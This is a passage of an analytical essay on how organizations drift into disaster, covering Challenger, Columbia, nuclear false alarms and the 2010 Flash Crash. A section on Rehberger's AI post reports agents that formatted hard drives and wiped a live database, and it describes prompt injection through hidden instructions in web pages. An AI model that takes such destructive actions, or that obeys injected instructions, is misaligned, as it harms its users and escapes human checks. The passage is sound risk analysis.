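In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had also eroded the secondary ring. Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", which formally barred further launches until someone resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. The explanation was that the weaker 100 psi check had missed a defective seal, so NASA would fly as long as every joint passed at 200 psi. Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy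 why the failed prediction for the nozzle had not cast doubt on the similar prediction for the field joints. Mulloy answered that the field joints were already checked at 200 psi.

By then some engineers no longer accepted the risk. In July Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!". Thiokol still asked NASA in December to close the problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". An entry dated 23 January 1986 listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

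### The night before the launch

On 27 January Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall was "appalled" but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

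The engineers' case was weaker because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he could not quantify the effect of cold. The 53°F limit was the temperature of the flight with the worst blow-by in a field joint, and the engineers were willing to allow it because that shuttle had come back.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that the motor was ready, but that night it had tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not. When NASA asked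 for further comments, nobody on the line objected. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* came out in 1996. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, a later essay, divides the explanation into three parts.

The normalization of deviance happened among the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters. Each decision to fly made sense to them at the time because they did not recognize the evidence of danger as such. The evidence was often mixed, as when the field joints on every recovered booster came back undamaged for two years after the erosion of 1981. Some of it seemed weak, because a cold spell like that of January 1985 was unlikely to return. By the summer of 1985, nozzle damage was so common that the group took it as a sign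 that the joint was behaving as predicted. Every safe landing strengthened their belief that the problem did not threaten the flight.

Vaughan uses the term "culture of production" to describe how schedules and costs became part of what people at NASA considered good engineering. NASA depended on Congress for annual funding and had declared the shuttle "operational" after four test flights, although every mission still produced surprises. It stopped flights to repair faults that clearly could destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not stop them for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

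Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" to explain why nobody outside the group stepped in. Senior reviewers knew about the erosion, and Vaughan does not claim that people hid it, but the reviewers relied on the group for the analysis. Each level of review also shortened what it passed on. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis lost its mention of temperature when it was condensed into a single chart. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for their budget, and the agency had cut their numbers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* Vaughan argued that the group's shared belief could not have lasted without these two conditions.

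### Did managers knowingly break the rules?

This account replaced a simpler explanation, which Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* calls "amoral calculation": managers under schedule pressure understood the danger and overrode their engineers anyway. The commission's view was fairly close to this. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette.

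Vaughan rejected that comparison. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that the engineering analysis and the successful flights had convinced the group that it was safe to fly. The waivers were a procedure under NASA's rules, although they look like rule-breaking to an outsider. The managers also had little to gain from knowingly gambling, since losing a shuttle would delay the program far longer than waiting for a warm day.

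Kroll and colleagues, who draw lessons for AI from Challenger and other disasters, write that people knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. At NASA, many people knew about the O-ring erosion, but far fewer thought it could destroy a shuttle.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years up to 1984 better than the last seven months before the launch. From the summer of 1985, Boisjoly, Ebeling and others at Thiokol openly disagreed with the official view, so the group no longer shared one belief. Mulloy and Hardy heard the engineers' objections by telephone the night before the launch. They may have sincerely believed the earlier analysis, but they still demanded proof of danger from engineers who had asked for the time and staff to look for it. That is a serious failing even if nobody calculated that the crew's lives were worth risking. Vaughan's account explains why the demand seemed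 reasonable to them, but it does not show that they had no choice.

### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds into the flight and damaged the left wing. The shuttle's design did not allow for falling foam, just as it had not allowed for eroding seals. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam may have come off on every mission, and that one part of the tank had shed it on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures.

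NASA had long treated foam damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance issue. After the Challenger accident, it introduced the term "in-family" for problems within its experience, so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. NASA came to class foam strikes as in-family, so they got less attention. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this a lower status than earlier foam losses from the same place and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

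Engineers who saw the foam strike on Columbia asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. As with Challenger in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

Vaughan saw a repetition because NASA had changed its people and procedures after 1986 but left much of the system in place. It replaced the managers involved, let engineers attend all the reviews and set up a new safety office. But the office never got the direct authority the commission had called for, and the programs that safety staff at the NASA centers checked still funded them. The commission had also blamed NASA's leaders for the pressure to launch, without tracing it to the White House and Congress, which set the budget. Later cuts undid some of the improvements.

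The Columbia accident is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, although Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, calls her book prescient because of it. Vaughan worked for the board, and according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. The accidents also differed in that the board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers had left about the seals. In that respect Columbia is the purer case of normalization, since hardly anyone seems to have thought the foam was dangerous before the flight.

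### Two models of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published a more general model in 1997. He pictured everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unmanageable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and workers move away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures push work toward the limit of safe operation.

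People don't notice how close they are to the boundary of safe operation, because a well-defended system tolerates mistakes. Suppose three technicians in different departments each check a pump, and one starts to skip the check on busy days. Nothing happens, because two checks remain. But the others may be doing the same for equally good reasons, and one day nobody checks the pump. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns would help only as long as someone kept countering the competing pressures. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to work near it safely.

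The safety researcher Sidney Dekker built on this work to describe a "drift into failure". *Conditions, Not Causes*, an essay on AI agents, summarizes the idea as an organization moving toward failure through decisions that each seem reasonable locally, while nobody inside can see how they add up. One of Dekker's examples is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in the tail wore out. The airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications over the years, with the regulator's approval.

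In Vaughan's cases, people see a departure from the standard, study it and decide that it is acceptable. Rasmussen's technicians may never see one, because each knows about only one skipped check. Dekker is closer to Rasmussen, but includes regulators and suppliers in the drift and puts more weight on how reasonable each step looked at the time. Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts imply different ways to prevent accidents. A gauge showing how many checks remained would help Rasmussen's technicians. NASA had already measured the erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but it lacked someone independent enough to reject the group's interpretation.

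### The problem of hindsight

All three models are easy to apply after a disaster. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the decisions that led to it and call them a drift. Every organization that runs complicated machines relaxes some of its original standards, often correctly, because the first designers were too cautious. Investigators who look only at the cases that ended badly cannot tell how often accepting a deviation leads to harm. The Columbia board made a similar point when it wrote that Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette was possible only in hindsight.

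Evidence that existed before the accident can answer part of this objection. At a minimum, an analyst would need the original written standard, a dated record of each departure from it, and the reason people gave for accepting each departure. That reason should also imply a prediction that could turn out wrong. Thiokol's analysis predicted a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, but in June 1985 engineers measured 0.171. An organization learning from experience would have reopened the analysis for every joint, but NASA adjusted the leak check and kept flying.

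The effect of cold was also visible in the flight record. On the evening before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage and saw no pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had heat damage to a field-joint ring, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%. The latest of the four cold flights took off only two weeks before Challenger, but without it the chance is still about 1%. Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, so the hypothesis predated the accident. However, these figures concern damage and could not have shown that a joint would fail completely at 31°F.

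To learn how dangerous the normalization of deviance is, researchers would have to choose organizations before any accident, record which deviations each one accepts, and count the accidents among organizations that accept deviations and among those that don't. NASA's history allows a limited comparison, because the agency grounded the shuttle fleet over some faults and flew with others, but two accidents at one agency are too few to estimate a rate.

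### Rehberger on AI

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although they know it is not. A model can misread an instruction, lose track of its task, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document, which is called "prompt injection". Rehberger therefore wants ordinary security controls on everything a model produces. Instead, companies increasingly let models act on their own output. Because this usually goes well, they drop the human check and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

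Rehberger describes how temporary shortcuts become the baseline, especially when companies are competing to be first. By the time he wrote, agents had formatted hard drives and wiped a company's live database. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm that made headlines.

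The essay gives good evidence that firms are selling products with a known weakness, since some vendors warn their own customers that an agent could compromise their computers. Competition between AI companies is also easy to observe and is a plausible counterpart to NASA's culture of production, but Rehberger does not trace its effect on any particular engineering decision.

The comparison assumes that AI developers, like the engineers Vaughan studied, share a belief that their systems are safe. Rehberger writes that developers are either unaware of the problem or simply accept it, but Vaughan's engineers knew about the erosion and had convinced themselves, with calculations, that it was safe. A company that expects some customers to suffer an attack and decides that the profits are worth it is closer to making the amoral calculation that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for the launch.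 It is also unclear what standard the vendors have departed from. NASA's design ruled out hot gas on the seals, whereas many AI companies may never have required a model's output to be safe to act on.

Rehberger has little evidence for structural secrecy either. Public warnings make it hard to argue that executives at these companies don't know about the risk, though they may see a much milder version of what their security teams write. Internal records could settle this, but they would have to show a limit that a company set before release, such as human approval for every payment an agent makes, and the incidents, analyses and meetings through which it gave up that limit. OpenAI's failure to act on warnings in the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face may be closer to this kind of evidence.

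## False alarms in nuclear command

On at least four days between 1979 and 1983, American or Soviet warning centres reported nuclear missile attacks that were not happening. No AI was involved, and neither government wanted a war. Faulty data, procedures written for speed, and leaders who had minutes to decide could together have started one. The possible harm was far greater than at Three Mile Island or in the shuttle program, so nuclear false alarms are the best historical case for a sociotechnical account of civilization-scale catastrophe.

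### From sensor to president

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, collected data from satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines and from radars that tracked the missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, considered this reliance on two different physical signals a critical safeguard. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts, two run by the Pentagon and one run by the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The sensors that looked for missiles launched from submarines also fed all four posts directly, so an officer could compare NORAD's analysis with the original signal.

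A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. Officers evaluated doubtful signals in telephone conferences. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 to evaluate possible threats. They escalated to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders and started measures to help the forces survive an attack, four times between October 1979 and June 1980. They had never reached the last step, a conference with the president.

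### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. This corrects the usual account that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

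Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display included more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a memo reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, that officers had recognized the alarm as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Coastal radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a missile from a nearby submarine, so in a real attack the first warheads might have landed before officers had decided whether the alarm was real.

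Brown concluded that the system had corrected the error before it could spread. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brown was right that the cross-check had worked, but conditions had made the error easier to catch. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, tension between the two countries was low, and officers were sceptical from the start.

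### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. The crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A Pentagon display later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed.

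Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognized within minutes that the data was false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the incident lasted 32 minutes, longer than the flight of a land-based missile. A Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes into the incident. Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but it also led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the night from declassified documents, finds no reasonable explanation for the conference.

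Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call in the middle of the night reporting 2,200 incoming missiles. A minute before he planned to wake Carter, a later call reported that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of the call and the number of missiles shown on the warning screens.

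The cause was a failing 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. Three days later, they ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and SAC sent its crews to the bombers again, although its officers knew by then that the system was producing false messages.

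NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the crews. These were good repairs, but Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified four years after its 1981 review that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

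The two judgments differ less than they seem to, because GAO was concerned with forces that had begun to react, while Hart and Goldwater considered the many decisions still needed before a bomber with its engines running could attack.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that had to validate such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the likely cause was sunlight. The satellite, the sun and high clouds above a missile base in Montana had lined up so that sunlight reflected off the clouds looked like rocket exhaust.

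Soviet radars gave the leadership at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. Relations with the United States were very tense. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles and reported the alarm as false. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Petrov believed that investigators later tried to blame him instead of admitting the equipment had gone into service too early.

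In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) gives reasons to doubt the common view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the leaders believed a warning, they could issue a "preliminary command" that made a launch possible, but the General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners chose this procedure partly because their radars would detect an attack too late for them to launch on warning alone. In Perrow's terms, they loosened the coupling between the alarm and the response. If this account is right, Petrov's decision was one safeguard among several, but Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews because hardly any documents are available.

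That slack may not last. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed and that the wording may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used high-reliability theory and normal accident theory to make competing predictions about America's nuclear forces. High-reliability theory predicted that backup systems, strict training, learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first would keep serious accidents extremely rare. Normal accident theory predicted that unforeseen interactions would keep producing dangerous incidents, and that secrecy and fear of blame would stop the organization from learning from them. Nuclear forces were a hard test for the second theory because they were well funded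 and disciplined, and everyone involved had a strong reason to avoid an accident.

Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls, many from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots who thought war had begun ran to their aircraft. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes another case, in which a long-range missile stood ready for a test launch in California when the crisis began. The Air Force armed other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads and then carried out the test, apparently without considering how it might look to Moscow.

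Some of the danger came from the safeguards. During the 1960s SAC kept a bomber circling over its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If the plane had hit the radar, or if a bomb had exploded, the accident would have looked like an attack. Similarly, the test message that NORAD used in 1980 to show that its lines were working created a new way to send a false warning.

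Sagan later generalized the point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which discusses guards at nuclear sites. Extra guards can all fail for the same reason, leave the work to each other, or encourage managers to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. A reply, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts that these effects occur but points out that more guards could still bring a benefit. Similarly, one bad safeguard in a warning system does not show that others are useless. NORAD's test message was a bad safeguard, but the direct line from the sensors to SAC was a very good one.

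Near misses are ambiguous evidence, since a defender of high-reliability theory can count each one as a success. How each incident was stopped is more informative. In 1979 and 1980 the main safeguard was a cross-check that engineers had designed for the purpose, which supports high-reliability theory more than Sagan's conclusion suggests. The car on the runway supports Sagan, because no plan relied on it. The evidence on learning is also mixed. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, when SAC repeated its own reaction within three days. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's final judgment that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected, and that the problems reflected inherent limits of organizational safety.

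### What eighty years without an accidental war can show

No false alarm has ever caused a nuclear war. This record rules out a very high risk, but not a risk that most people would find intolerable. The figures below are illustrative. If the yearly risk of war is *p*, the probability of 80 years without a war is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. At the 95% confidence level, 80 years without a war is therefore compatible with any yearly risk from zero to about 3.7%. A yearly risk of 1% is within that range, and it gives a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of at least one war in 50 years.

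The calculation unrealistically assumes a constant risk and independent years. The risk probably rises sharply in a crisis, partly because people interpret the same alarm differently than they would in calmer times. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a serious false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms will be real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, about 91% will be real, and an officer who dismisses one will probably be wrong. The calm response to the simulation in November 1979 is therefore weak evidence of how people would have responded to it during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

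The number of false alarms is not enough to estimate the risk of nuclear war. There were four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980. At that rate, the yearly risk would be about 2.7% if one conference in a hundred led to war, and about 0.003% if one in 100,000 did. Sagan's archival research shows that alarms and accidents happened more often than the public knew, but not what fraction of them would lead to war.

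### Mass death and extinction

A nuclear war started by mistake could kill more people than any disaster in history. The largest share of the deaths might come from nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates depend heavily on how much soot rises into the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a regional war and found a much smaller effect on the climate.

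The false alarms support the claim that mass death could happen without a machine that has aims of its own. But even the estimate of 5 billion deaths leaves nearly 3 billion survivors, and neither the false alarms nor the climate models show that those survivors could never rebuild.

### Software, AI and the time to decide

The operators who faced these alarms had little influence over the computers that produced them. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes how the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff required NORAD to use standard military computers that were not designed for its work. Eight contractors and four Air Force offices shared the project, and NORAD asked three times without success for the managers to move nearby. NORAD also tested software on the live system until the 1979 false alarm led it to build a separate test site for $16 million.

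*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on software in military accidents, argues that both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory begin their analysis too late, once a system is in use. Armed forces usually set the requirements first, hand development to contractors, and hear from operators near the end, when changes are expensive. In one of the article's examples, a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died. The software's timing became less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

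NORAD's history only partly fits this argument. GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and missing software checks, and found no link between the alarms and the rules for buying computers. But NORAD lacked a test site and a display for outgoing messages because of design decisions made long before any officer had to interpret the screens.

Governments have so far focused on the final decision to launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Under a promise that covers only the launch decision,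 AI could still sort the sensor data, judge whether an attack is under way and recommend a response.

People were in control throughout June 1980, but the crews still started their engines because of a faulty number. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* examines what would have happened if officers had been looking at an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. The false data in 1980 were recognizable because they were erratic and disagreed with the sensors. An AI system that combines every source into one consistent picture could remove those clues, unless officers can still see each sensor separately.

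AI might also make false alarms rarer, for instance by recognizing reflected sunlight. In the earlier illustration, if a system produced a tenth as many false alarms, about 91% of its attack reports on an ordinary day would still be false. Officers who had seen it perform well for years might find that hard to believe. Its developers also could not test it on real nuclear attacks, so they would have to rely on simulations.

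Recent research gives some reason to worry about both speed and trust. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued in 2025 that military AI can increase the risk of nuclear escalation even when it is used outside the nuclear forces, partly by leaving leaders less time to decide. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and in nearly all of them at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Those models are now several generations old, and they were playing leaders in a game, not advising officers. The experiment is a reason to test advisory systems in simulated crises before relying on them, but it does not measure how likely they are to cause a war.

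Whether AI shortens the time to decide depends largely on how commanders use the minutes it saves. If software analyses a signal in ten seconds instead of three minutes, officers could spend the difference checking the radars. If they planned for a faster launch instead, they would have no more time than before to question a false alarm.

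## The 2010 stock market Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next 15 minutes, with no news to explain either movement. Computers were trading with each other faster than anyone could follow, whereas officers in the nuclear false alarms had a few minutes to compare a screen with the radars. Most of the trading programs did what their owners had programmed them to do. They followed fairly simple rules and were not AI in today's sense, but together they produced a collapse that none of their owners wanted.

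### From one sell order to shares at a penny

Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official reconstruction that autumn. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract was worth about $55,000.

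In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had sold as many contracts in one day before, but it had used methods that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours.

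The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began to sell what they had bought, often to each other, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

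Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit when two nearly identical things have different prices. They bought cheap E-minis while selling the corresponding shares, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. By 2:45:28 Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing orders to buy had fallen below 1,050, less than 1% of the number that morning. At that moment the exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

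Many individual shares kept falling. The odd prices had caused automated systems at many firms to stop trading, so sell orders were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be filled. The consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and was back at $39.51 a minute later. One buyer paid almost $100,000 for an Apple share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from where the securities had started. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier price.

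### How selling can feed on its own volume

Waddell & Reed's program used trading volume to gauge how much more selling the market could absorb. But when fast traders resell the same contracts to one another, volume rises without any new demand. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) summarizes the official explanation as a loop in which the program's sales raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

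As a simplified example, suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. In one market, each contract the program sells goes directly to an investor who keeps it. In another, fast traders resell each one five times, so each sale by the program adds six trades to the volume.

| Minute | Program sells, no reselling | Total volume | Program sells, five resales | Total volume |
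|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,386 | 18,316 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 1,648 | 19,891 |
| 7 | 989 | 10,989 | 1,930 | 21,582 |

If each contract sold leads to *m* trades, the program's sales settle at 900/(1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute. That gives 989 without reselling (*m* = 1) and 1,957 when each contract is resold five times (*m* = 6). Once *m* passes about 11, sales keep growing every minute.

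Now suppose long-term investors will buy 1,000 contracts a minute at the current price. Without resales, they can buy everything the program sells. With five resales, fast traders have to hold the excess, which passes 4,000 contracts in the seventh minute. If they will not hold more than that, they also start selling, and the price has to fall until somebody else wants to buy.

Each program followed its rule correctly. But Waddell & Reed presumably did not want to sell billions of dollars' worth of contracts into a collapsing market, so its program did not do quite what the company intended. One could call that a small case of misalignment, although the program had no plan and would not have resisted correction. Setting a minimum price would have limited the damage.

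### What the high-frequency traders did

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the E-mini trades of 6 May and the three days before it. Their data identified the buying and selling accounts in every trade, and they sorted these more than 15,000 accounts by how each one traded.

| Class of trader | Trading pattern | During the crash |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders (16 accounts) | Bought and sold constantly and held little | Never held more than about 4,000 contracts |
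| Market makers | Similar, but traded far less often | Never held more than 1,500 |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Built up a large position over the day | Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than buyers bought |
| Opportunistic traders | Moved in and out more slowly, often between markets | Bought most of the excess |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts a day | Made up less than 1% of trading |

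The high-frequency traders did not start the crash. At first they bought as prices fell, but the limits they usually kept on their holdings were tiny compared with an order for 75,000 contracts. It is harder to establish whether they made the crash worse. An early version of the study concluded that their response had worsened the market's volatility, but the published version makes no causal claim, because traders' holdings and prices affect each other. It reports that they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices fell considerably further.

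The main published finding is that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the days before. On those earlier days, they made 34% of all purchases from standing offers, but 58% of the last ones before a price rise. They took the remaining offers from slower traders just before the price rose, and sold to the remaining buy orders just before it fell. This does little visible harm on a calm day, but it could help exhaust buy orders when they are already scarce. No rule required any trader in the E-mini to keep buying, so the market depended on firms that were free to stop when buyers were scarcest.

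The CFTC and SEC staff based part of their account on an early version of this study, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

### Sarao and the search for a culprit

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from home. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015) accused Sarao of "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. From 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. on the day of the crash, Sarao's software offered up to 3,600 contracts at prices slightly above the market. It changed these orders more than 19,000 times so that nobody would accept them. The orders made up between 20% and 29% of the visible offers to sell, and CFTC (2015) put their downward pressure on the price at close to $200 million. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

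Sarao later admitted to manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May, in a settlement that included more than $38 million in penalties (CFTC, 2016). In 2020, the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

Sarao was guilty of spoofing, but it is unclear how much this contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing was the cause. They studied every order, millisecond by millisecond, and found that offers as far from the market price as Sarao's had almost no relation to later price movements. They concluded that Waddell & Reed's order and the nervous market were enough to explain the crash. The timing also counts against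 the prosecutors, because Sarao cancelled his main orders about two minutes before the steepest fall began, although smaller spoof orders continued until 2:45. But Aldrich and colleagues could not see the programs other firms were running, so they could not rule out that some of these reacted to Sarao's orders and drove other traders away.

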